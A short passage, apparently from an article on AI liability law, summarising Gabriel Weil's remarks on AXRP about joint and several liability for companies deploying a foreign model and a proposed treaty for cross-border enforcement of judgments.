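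Suits can still reach American companies that build on such a model. Weil told AXRP that most states let an injured person collect the full damages from any one of several responsible companies. Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes a model, a Texas start-up adapts it for medical questions, and a pharmacy chain offers it to customers. If all three were responsible for a customer's injury, the customer could collect everything from the pharmacy chain, which would then have good reason to check the next model more carefully.

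No such company is involved when an attacker runs the model on his own computer. His victims could sue him, but he would probably be dead, in prison or without money. They could also sue the foreign developer and win, but no court in its own country would enforce the judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits it may not be feasible.
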